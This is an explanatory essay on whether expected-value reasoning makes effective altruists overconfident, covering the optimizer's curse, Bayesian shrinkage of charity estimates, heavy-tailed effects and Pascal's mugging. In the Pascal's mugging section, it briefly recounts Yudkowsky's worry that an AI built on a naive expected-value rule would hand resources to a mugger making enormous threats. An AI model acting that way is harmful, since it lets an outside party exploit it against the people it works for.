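# Do expected-value models make effective altruists overconfident?

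## The charge and the terms needed to judge it

Effective altruism is a movement and a research project whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with a given amount of money or time. A small group of philosophers and charity workers at Oxford coined the name in 2011. Their leader, the philosopher William MacAskill, later wrote a definition for academic use, as Dragicevic reports in *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (2022). It covers both working out how to do the most good per unit of resources and acting on the findings. It tentatively takes "the good" to mean everyone's well-being, counted impartially. Much of the motivation comes from how widely charities seem to differ in effectiveness. In one comparison of more than a hundred health interventions that Dragicevic cites, $1,000 averted anywhere from 0.02 to 300 disability-adjusted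 life years (a unit that combines years lost to early death with years lived in ill health), with a median of 5. If such figures are even roughly right, which intervention a donor funds matters more than how much they give.

Two American organisations do this kind of estimating on a large scale. GiveWell looks for programmes, mostly in global health, that save or improve the most lives per dollar. In the year to January 2026, it directed $427 million to programmes that it expects to save about 86,000 lives, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). It has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, and it renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025).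 It also funds work on farm animals, pandemics and the risks of artificial intelligence, and it chooses causes by how important, neglected by other donors and tractable they are. Where a goal is hard to measure, such as reducing the chance of catastrophic bioterrorism, it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less useful and relies more on qualitative comparison.

### Two ways to spend $5,000

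An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a donor can give $5,000 to one of two grants. The first would save one life for certain. The second has a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing human extinction and so securing 10^14 (a hundred trillion) future lives. The first grant has an expected value of one life and the second has an expected value of 10^14 × 10^−10 = 10,000 lives, so a donor who ranks options by expected value chooses the second.

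Suppose the donor thinks there is a 99.99% chance that the whole model behind the long shot is worthless and the money would achieve nothing. The long shot's expected value falls from 10,000 lives to one, which still equals the life saved for certain, so even near-total disbelief is not enough to reject it. If the future holds ten times as many people, the long shot is worth ten times as much as the certain option. But if her doubt rises to 99.9999%, with the original population, the long shot is worth only a hundredth of a life. Her choice therefore depends on the difference between 99.99% and 99.9999% doubt, which few people have any feel for.

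The example resembles published arguments. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its impact on the far future. The most cautious of their three estimates of the number of future beings is 10^14, or ten billion lives a century for a million years. (Their main estimate is 10^24.) They assume at least a 0.1% chance that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. On those minimum figures, the $1 billion has a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing such a catastrophe. A $5,000 donation's proportional share of that chance is about one in 20 billion, which amounts to 5,000 expected lives on the cautious estimate. For comparison, they use anti-malarial bednets,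 which save a life for about $4,000. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence guides such estimates. The critical essay *Against Longtermism* quotes a similar calculation, in which $10,000 spent on preventing a repressive world government does the expected good of saving 100 lives, while bednets save one life for every $3,500.

In fairness to this reasoning, the tiny number is one donor's share of a much larger probability for society as a whole. But the donor still has to decide about her share, and every factor in it is a guess.

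Explicit expected-value reasoning means ranking options by the output of a formula, regardless of how reliable its inputs are. The phrase comes from inside the movement. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, criticised the practice in 2011 in GiveWell's *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. It gives the "99.99% likely to be wrong" defence as an example of the error, along with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger extracts money by making a big enough threat.

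### What the critics allege

Outsiders tend to state the charge broadly. Carleton University's *What can the philanthropic sector take from the downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, a commentary on the effective altruist donor whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, describes the movement as "mistaking mathematical precision for truth." The philosopher Joshua Stein makes the charge more carefully in *When We Don't Know What We Owe* (2023), arguing that effective altruism has oversimplified both the varieties and the scope of uncertainty. The most technically informed version comes from a former research analyst who was the point person on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of two and a half years. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) warns against treating all uncertainty as a matter of precise probabilities.

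These complaints run together four claims that could be true or false separately.

When someone estimates the benefits of many charities and picks the most promising, the estimate for that charity is likely to be too high. This can happen even if the estimators are neither hopeful nor dishonest and their errors are as often too low as too high, because a charity is more likely to be picked if its benefit was overestimated. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Comparing estimates with later results would show how large the bias is. The bias matters most when it differs between charities, because overstating every charity's benefit by the same factor would not change their ranking.

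One charge is that effective altruists state uncertainty ranges that are too narrow, or give none. A commenter on *Good Judgment with Numbers*, an essay defending the movement's use of quantities, complains that people repeat GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life saved by the Against Malaria Foundation, but hardly any of them know whether GiveWell would be surprised by $9,000. Another commenter compares this to a mechanic's estimate of $1,000 for a repair, where the customer should understand that $1,200 is possible but has a right to be annoyed at $2,000. GiveWell (2021), in a guide last updated in November 2025, estimates that its four top programmes cost $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved. It rounds up to the nearest $500 to avoid suggesting false precision and calls its estimates "often highly uncertain". These caveats answer the accusation of feigned certainty, but they don't give a range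 around each estimate. Testing the charge means collecting stated ranges and counting how often the true value falls inside them.

Nobody can judge tiny probabilities well enough to justify the weight that the formula gives them. A forecaster who made one independent one-in-ten-billion forecast every second would wait, on average, more than three hundred years to see one come true. Such forecasts can't be checked directly, so the evidence has to come from how people handle probabilities that are small but large enough to check.

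Simplified models omit things that would change the answer. Stein lists uncertainty about the risks themselves, about values, about what counts as a single act or consequence, and about what other people will do. The analyst gives the example of mass deworming in places where nearly all infections are light. The case for its high value there extrapolates from a study in a place with far heavier infections and additional species of worm. GiveWell applied discounts for this, but the analyst doubts that anyone, however sceptical and careful, can make such an extrapolation reliably. One can test a claim of omission by adding the missing factor to the model and seeing whether the ranking changes.

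### Two meanings of "abstracted from psychology"

Critics also say that expected-value models abstract from psychology, which can mean two different faults. One is that a model may ignore the psychology of the person who fills it in. It multiplies one guess by another without adjusting for the guesser's known tendencies, such as optimism about a favoured project. This matters for much of grant-making, because Open Philanthropy's decisions "rely crucially on our uncertain, subjective judgments", as Muehlhauser (2016) writes in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*.

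A model may also ignore how people in the programme actually behave. A bednet protects a child only if the family hangs it and keeps using it. This fault is easier to repair because surveyors can observe what people do. A photograph in GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* shows a surveyor going house to house in a Ugandan village to check whether households still have and use their nets.

A field experiment on walking shows how the two faults can occur together. Researchers paid local government officials and private-sector employees for accurate forecasts of how much people would walk when the reward was charitable. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) reports that the officials predicted 6,876 steps on average and the employees 6,926, while the actual figure was 5,905. Only about a quarter of the forecasts came within 5% of that figure. The average predictions were also higher than the 6,740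 steps that people walked for a financial reward, so an official who made the average forecast and compared it with that result would have wrongly ranked the charitable scheme above the financial one. She would have misjudged the walkers and entered her own optimism into the model as data.

### Measuring confidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" in several senses, two of which are relevant here. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) defines overestimation as thinking one's performance, ability or chance of success is better than it is, as when a student who got three quiz questions right believes he got five. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people questions such as the length of the Nile and request ranges that should contain the right answer 90% of the time, the ranges contain it less than half the time.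 Moore and Healy's overestimation concerns a person's own performance, so critics of effective altruism in effect broaden the term when they apply it to a charity's benefits. The two errors can still occur separately. An evaluator whose cost estimates are right on average but whose ranges usually miss the true cost is overprecise without overestimating anything. Another might overestimate a charity's benefit by a factor of two, yet give ranges wide enough to reflect the uncertainty.

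Moore and Healy found that people overestimate themselves on hard tasks and underestimate themselves on easy ones, whereas overprecision is more persistent. Critics who cite general human overconfidence therefore have better evidence that ranges are too narrow than that estimated benefits are too high.

Overprecision can still lead to overestimation through the prior, which is what one believed about a quantity before seeing a particular estimate of it. GiveWell gives the example of a restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars and another with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people trust the second more, because they know roughly how good restaurants are and three reviews are too few to override that knowledge. The less reliable an estimate is, the further one should move it towards the prior, an adjustment known as shrinkage. An evaluator who thinks a shaky estimate is solid will shrink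 it too little, so a high estimate will stay higher than the evidence justifies.

It is hard to choose the right prior. For a deworming charity, it could be based on the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and GiveWell noted that it had none of these figures. The former analyst likewise argues in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* that the data for a proper adjustment do not exist, because nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most philanthropic programmes. A commenter replied that any particular prior is as hard to attack as to defend. That is true, so two careful people can start from the same estimate, choose different priors and reach very different answers.

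Forecasts with a yes-or-no outcome can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) gives an example of the kind of forecast that Open Philanthropy's staff record: 70% confidence that a grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. If about 70% of the forecasts made with 70% confidence come true, the staff are well calibrated at that level.

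The Brier score measures accuracy as the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, which is why Open Philanthropy treats 0.25 as chance-level performance. Suppose a grant-maker gives ten projects a 90% chance each and seven succeed. Her score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time, although she was right about most of them. Had she said 70% for every project, she would have scored 0.21, but she still would not have known which seven would succeed. The Brier score combines calibration with resolution, the separate skill of telling likely successes from likely failures.

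Low forecasts help to separate the two kinds of error. Projects that grant-makers rate at 10% will succeed less than 10% of the time if the grant-makers expect too much success, but more than 10% of the time if they are too confident about both success and failure. The score doesn't help with forecasts of very unlikely events, however. When an event fails to happen, forecasts of one in a million and one in ten billion both score zero to eleven decimal places, though the expected values they imply differ by a factor of 10,000.

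### The defenders' reply

Defenders answer that every choice weighs chances against stakes, whether or not anyone writes the numbers down. The donor who picks the sure life has in effect judged that the long shot's probability is too low, or that its prize counts for too little. *Good Judgment with Numbers* adds that using a number does not imply any particular degree of confidence. The essay calls a handwavy expected-value estimate "very weak evidence" against a well-founded prior expectation. It recommends judgement informed by quantities rather than obedience to the formula, with respect for laws and rights as a guard against clever but mistaken reasoning. On this view, the model should be compared with unaided judgement, which has a poor record in charity. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021) review research finding that many donors treat giving as a matter of personal preference and follow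 emotional appeal, and that misconceptions and biases mislead even those who want to be effective.

The reply is strongest where the gaps are large and the inputs measurable. Training one guide dog in the United States costs about $40,000, according to figures Dragicevic cites, and the same money could pay for surgery to cure more than 2,000 people in Africa of blindness from trachoma, an eye infection. Even if that estimate were a hundred times too high, the surgery would still help twenty people for every one helped by a dog. The long shot's 10,000-to-one advantage is larger but less secure, because it depends on a single guessed probability that could be wrong by a factor of more than 10,000. And even if a method beats unaided judgement, its users may not have the right degree of confidence in its results.

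Defenders also ask what critics would do instead. One commenter on the former analyst's post pointed out that some version of the optimizer's curse affects every way of choosing, including a preference for options that look good under many models, so the curse alone is not a reason to drop expected value. Another, who agreed with nearly all of the post, worried more about effective altruists who quantify little or nothing. The analyst did not claim to have a full solution, and asked for extra scepticism when people use probabilities in a field where they don't know whether they are well calibrated.

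## Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Smith and Winkler, two specialists in decision analysis (the formal comparison of options by their expected value), named the optimizer's curse. Their 2006 paper, *The Optimizer's Curse*, starts from the fact that no analysis is perfect, so value estimates contain errors. In its simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum quotes on its page *Optimizer's curse*, an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all truly worth zero. Her estimates are unbiased, meaning that her errors would average zero over many attempts. The errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1. If she picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 on average, although the option is worth zero.

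The highest estimate is too low only if all three estimates are too low, which happens one time in eight. Its average error also grows with the number of options, to 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, because a longer list is more likely to include a large overestimate.

The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If each option is better than the next by one standard deviation of the error, the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of three standard deviations, the average shortfall drops to 0.07 and she picks the best option 98% of the time. These figures come from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), whose original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

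Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overrates a prize tends to win it and overpay. According to a review in *Decision System Engineering* (2026), the winning bids in a 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope totalled $900 million, while the second-highest bids totalled $370 million. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. The same problem can arise without rival bidders when a charity evaluator compares many programmes and picks the one with the highest estimate.

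### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

In a 2011 essay for GiveWell, Karnofsky made a related case against explicit expected-value reasoning. The donors he criticised admitted that their estimates were rough, but argued that a rough estimate was as likely to be too low as too high, so they could use it as the expected value, perhaps after a deduction for waste. In 2010, for example, Will Crouch (later MacAskill) of Giving What We Can, a group that promotes effective giving, argued for recommending the charity Deworm the World. About 74% of its spending went on deworming programmes. A standard reference work put the cost of deworming at $3.40 per disability-adjusted life year, so even if the charity wasted all its other money, the cost would rise only to $4.60, still far below the same work's figure for bednets. This calculation allows for waste but not for the possibility that the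 $3.40 estimate was too low.

Karnofsky had practical objections as well as a formal one. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If they rank the options by raw estimates, they will leave the child and fund the research. Ranking this way also gives charities a reason to advertise a high theoretical figure and disclose little about what they do, since disclosure can only bring the figure down.

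Karnofsky illustrates a better method by comparing a restaurant that has three five-star reviews with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, treats every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 when he wrote. With the same adjustment, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70. The first score falls much further because it is based on only three real reviews.

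Charities have no count of reviews, so the essay uses spreads instead. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Let the prior be a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Let the estimate be x, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is e. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then gives:

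adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

The adjusted estimate is an average of the prior mean and the original estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Karnofsky illustrated this with a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and an estimate of 10. If the estimate's error also has a standard deviation of 1, the two weights are equal and the adjusted estimate is 5. If the error's standard deviation is 10, the estimate has a hundredth of the prior's weight and the adjusted estimate is 10/101, or about 0.1.

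| Standard deviation of the error | Share of the weight on the estimate | Adjusted value of an estimate of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | about 1% | about 0.1 |

The discount depends on the square of the error, so it grows faster than most people would guess. Karnofsky had seen donors multiply optimistic estimates by 10% or 20% and regard that as cautious. Whether it is cautious depends on how weak the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior, and a round-number discount reflects neither. (With an extravagant claim whose error is as large as the claim itself, the formula even gives a lower value the more the claimant promises.)

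If the prior and the error were both as described, though, an evaluator would see an estimate as high as the 10 in the table's second row less than once in a trillion programmes. Anyone who did see one should suspect either that the prior is too narrow, in which case the estimate should be discounted less, or that the error is larger than stated, in which case it should be discounted more. Much of the later argument is about which is right.

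Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, replied in the comments that the essay conflated choosing the option with the highest expected value and calculating that value from raw figures. He defended choosing by expected value but agreed that relying on raw figures was a mistake. He added that his organisation already moved its estimates informally towards the average for the type of programme, and moved them further when the evidence was weaker. Karnofsky answered that Giving What We Can had published the raw figures but no analysis of how large their errors might be. Amodei thought the problem was more than technical, and that expected value could be the right goal but a poor working method, because people who write numbers down are tempted to take them literally and forget the caveats.

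So nobody in this exchange defended ranking by unadjusted estimates. If the estimates already include the right adjustment, picking the highest one doesn't lead to disappointment on average. Smith and Winkler had recommended the same kind of Bayesian correction, calling it "disciplined skepticism".

### When the curse changes the choice

An option can be the best one even if its estimate is inflated. In a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse means an analyst will expect too much from her decisions, not that she is deciding badly.

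*How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) gives an example in which random error is the only problem. A government runs randomised trials of 2,000 health programmes. Their true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the trials' errors have the same standard deviation. A programme that scores 4 then has an expected quality of only 2, because on average half of such a score is luck. The trials are unbiased in the usual sense, since repeated trials of one programme would average out to its true quality. But a donor has to infer quality from a score, and the expected quality is half the score. Halving all the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the programme with the highest score is still the best choice.

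Ranking programmes by their raw estimates can mislead a donor when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose an evaluator compares ten well-studied programmes with ten speculative ones. In both groups, the true effects average 100 lives saved per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 50. The estimates have standard errors of 25 for the well-studied programmes and 100 for the speculative ones. On average, the speculative programme with the highest estimate will appear to save 272 lives per million dollars but will actually save 134. The well-studied programme with the highest estimate will appear to save 186 and will actually save 169. A donor who picks the highest estimate overall will usually choose a speculative programme and save about a fifth fewer lives than if she had ignored the speculative group.

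The formula corrects this by giving the well-studied estimates a weight of 80% and the speculative ones 20%. It also accounts for the value of research, which Karnofsky complained was missing from explicit expected-value reasoning. A donor who could fund only the speculative programmes would gain by spending up to a fifth of her budget on studies that cut the error in the estimates from 100 to 25.

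Speculative programmes might be better on average, because evaluators have already found the obvious good ones among those that are easy to study. To model this, Neyman gives half of the 2,000 trials an error of 3, so that only a tenth of any difference from the average is believable, and makes the programmes in those trials better by one standard deviation. Even so, after adjustment the best-looking programme from the reliable trials will very probably look better than the best-looking one from the noisy trials, because the evaluator can't tell which programmes in the noisy group are outstanding.

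School results show the effect of unequal reliability in real data. Luck affects average scores more in small schools, because each average covers fewer pupils. *Decision System Engineering* reports that six of the 50 top-scoring schools in Pennsylvania were among the smallest 3% of schools, four times their expected share. The review adds that places with little data appear unusually often at both extremes. Someone who looked only at the top of the list might conclude that small schools teach better, without seeing that they are also overrepresented at the bottom.

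Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu made a similar point about people in 2012. They wrote in their abstract, quoted in Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners*, that the highest performers "may not have the highest expected ability". Whether they do depends on whether such an extreme performance could come from skill or only from luck.

Evaluators often don't know how reliable an estimate is, and then a higher estimate can be a reason to expect a worse programme. In the last version of Neyman's example, most trials have errors between 1 and 3, some have larger errors, and nobody knows which. A programme's expected quality rises with its score to a peak of 0.57 at a score of about 2.8, then falls, because a very high score mainly suggests a very noisy trial. No result could convince the evaluator that a programme belongs in the top quarter. The exact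 peak depends on Neyman's assumptions about the errors, but evaluators are justified in judging a result "too good to be true" whenever extreme errors are more common than extreme successes.

### The objection from heavy tails

Many effective altruists think that the true effects of charities have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few programmes are vastly better than the typical one. If so, an extremely high estimate may mean that the evaluator has found one of those programmes, and a normal prior will shrink the estimate far too much.

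Karnofsky's own example shows how strong this objection can be. If the estimate is still 10 with an error of 1, but one programme in a million belongs to an exceptional group whose true values have a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the adjusted value rises from 5 to 9.9. An ordinary programme would almost never produce an estimate of 10, so this one is nearly certain to be exceptional, and its estimate is hardly shrunk at all.

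With an error of 10, the same allowance makes no visible difference, and the adjusted value stays at about 0.1. Measurement error alone gives about one in six ordinary programmes an estimate of 10 or more, so a high estimate is hardly any evidence that a programme is exceptional. Heavy tails in the true effects therefore support high estimates only when the estimates are reliable.

Data from medicine fit this pattern. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How much do you believe your results?* describes research on more than 20,000 effects in the Cochrane database, a collection of medical trial results. The researchers divided each effect by its standard error and found that a distribution with very heavy tails fitted the results well. This implies that small effects should shrink a lot and very large ones hardly at all. "Large" here means large relative to the standard error, so the evidence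 supports trusting precise measurements but gives little support to big claims. In the commenter's example, a finding that breastfeeding makes people four times richer, with a standard error of 2, should shrink heavily, while a finding that it makes them 1% richer, with a standard error of 0.01%, should hardly shrink.

Another commenter ran simulations with various distributions and concluded that one can probably trust trial results even if errors are half the size of the true differences. That is reasonable advice for choosing between programmes, but it understates how much the results can exaggerate the good the chosen one will do. With normal distributions, a fifth of its apparent advantage would still be luck.

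Errors can also have heavy tails, and the effect of selecting the highest estimates depends on whether the error or the true value has the heavier tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, treats an estimate as the true value plus an independent error. If the error has light tails, as in a normal distribution, selecting for higher estimates keeps raising the average true value of the options chosen. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the value's, the gains from stricter selection eventually disappear, and the options with the most extreme estimates are on average no better than ones picked at random. Thomas and Kwa warn that independence is a strong assumption. More ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and larger errors.

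*Whether or Where?* (2026), a paper on choosing among the outputs of AI systems, shows more generally that a higher estimate never lowers the best guess of the true value, whatever the prior, if the errors belong to a broad class that includes the normal distribution. With heavy-tailed errors, the best guess can rise and then fall back to the prior mean as the estimate increases. When the size of the error varies from option to option, the best guess can fall below the prior mean.

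*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates competition among fifty firms. Each firm has an even chance of being highly skilled and keeps the luck it had when it entered the market. In every period, the worst-performing tenth leave and new firms replace them. When luck follows a normal distribution, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. When luck is very heavy-tailed, the share rises at first but eventually falls back to nearly 50%, because only extremely lucky firms survive.

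The sampling error in a large randomised trial is close to normal, but a cost-effectiveness estimate usually multiplies the trial result by other uncertain figures, such as the death rate in a new region or how long the benefit lasts. The errors in these figures multiply too, and occasionally produce a hugely inflated estimate. The heavy-tail objection is therefore most convincing for programmes with large trials and little extrapolation, and least convincing for speculative causes, where it is most needed.

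Correcting an estimate can also shrink it too much. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) reports simulations in which the true effects had heavy tails but the correction assumed a normal prior. In the most extreme case, the corrected figures were less accurate than the raw ones. An evaluator who applied Karnofsky's formula mechanically could reject the best programme she has found.

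To know how much to shrink an estimate, an evaluator needs both the spread of the true effects and the spread of the errors, including the shape of their tails. She sees only the spread of the estimates, which combines the two. The wide range of results in the comparison of health interventions that Dragicevic cites also combines them. Karnofsky told Ord in 2011 that error might account for much of the variation in the reference work that Giving What We Can relied on.

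Suppose the estimates for a large set of programmes vary by multiples, so we apply the formula to their logarithms. One programme looks 100 times as good as the typical one. If 80% of the variance in the logarithms comes from real differences between programmes and 20% from error, the best guess is that the programme is about 40 times as good. If the proportions are reversed, the best guess is about 2.5 times, even though the published estimates would look the same.

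Independent teams could help separate real effects from errors by estimating the same programmes and comparing their answers. But if they rely on the same mistaken study, their answers will agree and the error will look like a real effect. Checking estimates against what later happened is a better test, where possible.

### The objection that nobody knows the prior

Even with a perfect measure of an estimate's error, an analyst would still have to choose a prior. GiveWell has had difficulty choosing a comparison group for a deworming charity, and there is no agreed way to do it. BeerAdvocate had an obvious average to use, but it still had to decide how many extra reviews to add, and it gave no formal reason for choosing ten. Karnofsky believed the site had once used a larger number and that its rankings changed dramatically when it switched.

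David Barry, another commenter on Karnofsky's essay, showed how much can depend on the assumed spread. He took a rough figure of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed it described a charity in the top 5% of those doing such work. A typical charity would then save a life for $260 if the middle 95% of these charities differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, and for $4,500 if they differed by a factor of 10,000. Barry attributed the narrow range to Giving What We Can and the wide one to GiveWell. On his account, the two organisations could agree about the published evidence and still disagree by a factor of 17 about how much a typical charity spends to save a life.

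The choice of prior can also reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with ten well-studied and ten speculative programmes, both groups had a true average of 100 lives per million dollars. If the speculative group's average were above 134, its best-looking programme would become the better option. A donor can reasonably use one prior to compare two malaria programmes, but needs two to compare malaria with pandemic prevention, and a modest disagreement about either prior may determine which ranks higher.

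Karnofsky relied largely on intuition to choose a prior. He thought his mind drew on many reference classes at once, and that a formal prior limited to what he could name and justify would often be less accurate. He preferred to present his intuitions openly as intuitions and let others challenge them. He admitted that "going with one's gut" can be an excuse for believing what one wants to believe. An intuitive prior is also hard for others to check, whereas two people can at least use Barry's calculation to see where they differ.

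The difficulty of choosing a prior doesn't justify doing without one. In the formula, an estimate keeps its full value only if the prior's standard deviation is infinite. That would mean a charity is as likely to be a million times better than the best known one as to be ordinary, which nobody believes. When people said that their priors were too weak to matter, Karnofsky similarly replied that anyone who has acted and seen the results knows something about how much good actions usually do. An evaluator can also try several plausible priors. If the same programme ranks first under all of them, the choice among them affects only the size of the estimate.

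### The curse in published research

Professional analysts often make the same mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked at 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade. Each paper estimated how much using data would improve some decision, such as which customers should get a discount. All but two used a method open to the winner's curse. They built a statistical model of what would happen to each person under each option, chose the rule that did best in the model, and then used modelled outcomes again to estimate the gain. A rule that does well because of the model's mistakes will also look good when the same mistakes enter the evaluation.

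To see how large the false gains could be, Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in cities. Several countries have placed thousands of refugees using algorithms designed to send people where they are most likely to find work, within each city's capacity. Published studies had estimated that these algorithms would raise employment by 22% to 75%. The simulated data closely resembled the real setting, except that no way of assigning people could do better than chance, yet the usual method still estimated gains of around 60%.

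The standard precaution is to split the data, using one half to choose the rule and the other to evaluate it. This removes luck that is peculiar to one half, but Bastani and colleagues show that it can fail even when the models are accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data. Models simplify, and where data are thin their predictions move towards some default, so two models built on separate halves can make the same error. If both overestimate how well a type of refugee will do in a city where officials have rarely sent them, a rule based on the first model will send many such people there, and an evaluation based on the second will overstate the benefit. Charity evaluators run a similar risk when a second team checks a cost-effectiveness estimate but accepts the first team's extrapolation.

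A safer method uses past assignments that officials made at random. It takes the people who were sent, by chance, where the new rule would have sent them, and weights their actual outcomes. Its results can be very imprecise, which is one reason researchers avoid it. The simulation does not prove that refugee matching is useless. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the teams behind the published estimates established gains without relying on modelled outcomes.

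The finding applies only partly to charity, because Bastani and colleagues were studying rules that treat different people differently. When researchers compare a few programmes by giving each to everyone in a randomly chosen group, the average results are unbiased, and splitting the data removes the winner's curse. A ranking of charities based directly on such averages would need only the ordinary correction for luck. GiveWell's deworming estimate is more vulnerable, because a new sample from the place of the original study would not show whether it was wrong to extrapolate to lightly infected places.

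## Tiny probabilities of enormous benefits

Philosophers use Pascal's mugging to test the kind of reasoning that favours the $5,000 long shot over saving one life for certain.

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun tries to talk Blaise Pascal out of his wallet. The mugger promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal thinks the chance of that is perhaps one in a thousand and refuses, adding that he would trust a promise of 2,000 times the contents much less. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however generous, at one in ten quadrillion (10^−16). Pascal considers the wallet worth one happy day and values each extra happy day equally, so the mugger promises him 10^18 of them. The expected value of the offer is 10^18 × 10^−16 = 100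 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

Pascal was right at first to give larger promises lower probabilities. His mistake was to then name a single probability for all of them, which let the mugger choose the prize afterwards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, had named the problem two years earlier in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) and explained why doubting larger promises more might not be enough. His mugger demands five dollars and threatens to kill 3^^^^3 people, a number written in a notation for repeated powers. 3^^3 is already 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion layers. One formal version of Occam's razor makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is. The mugger's number takes only a few symbols to describe, so the stakes can grow far faster than the probability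 shrinks. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to follow such a rule would obey the mugger, whereas a person would dismiss the threat. He said he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, but he had no solution that satisfied him. Some readers replied that refusing might just as easily save those people, so the possibilities cancel out. But they would have to cancel exactly, because with so many lives at stake the slightest imbalance would determine whether to pay.

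Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) uses similar arithmetic but involves no magic. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes it in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series arguing that such estimates are inflated. In 2013 Bostrom put the expected loss from an existential catastrophe at more than 10^16 human lives, even if humanity never settles space or creates digital minds. Cutting the risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, would then be worth at least 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives. If bednets save a life for $4,000, saving that many lives with bednets would cost $400 billion. On these figures, a donor should prefer the tiny cut in risk if it costs less than that.

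In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2020), a stranger in a pub uses this kind of argument to try to persuade a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He appeals to research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential instead of claiming magical powers.

Someone who thinks Pascal should have kept his wallet can give an epistemic reason or a normative one. The epistemic reason is that he had no basis for the figure of 10^−16, and a better estimate would have made the offer look bad. The normative reason is that such a small chance should not count in full, even if the figure was right. The charge that effective altruists are overconfident is mainly epistemic, but many replies to it address the normative question.

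### Shrinking an extravagant claim

Karnofsky gave an epistemic answer to the mugger by applying the shrinkage formula to a claim with almost no evidence behind it. The prior again has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action has value X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The formula then gives an adjusted value of X/(X² + 1). Making the claim ten times larger makes its error variance a hundred times larger, so for large claims the adjusted value falls to about a tenth of what it was.

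| Claimed value | Adjusted value | Value if there is a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | about 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.000001 | 100 |

The last column shows why a fixed discount doesn't protect against a mugger, who can promise more. In GiveWell's essay, Karnofsky says the formula fits his intuition that a threat to harm one person deserves more weight than a threat to harm a hundred, because the smaller threat is more plausible.

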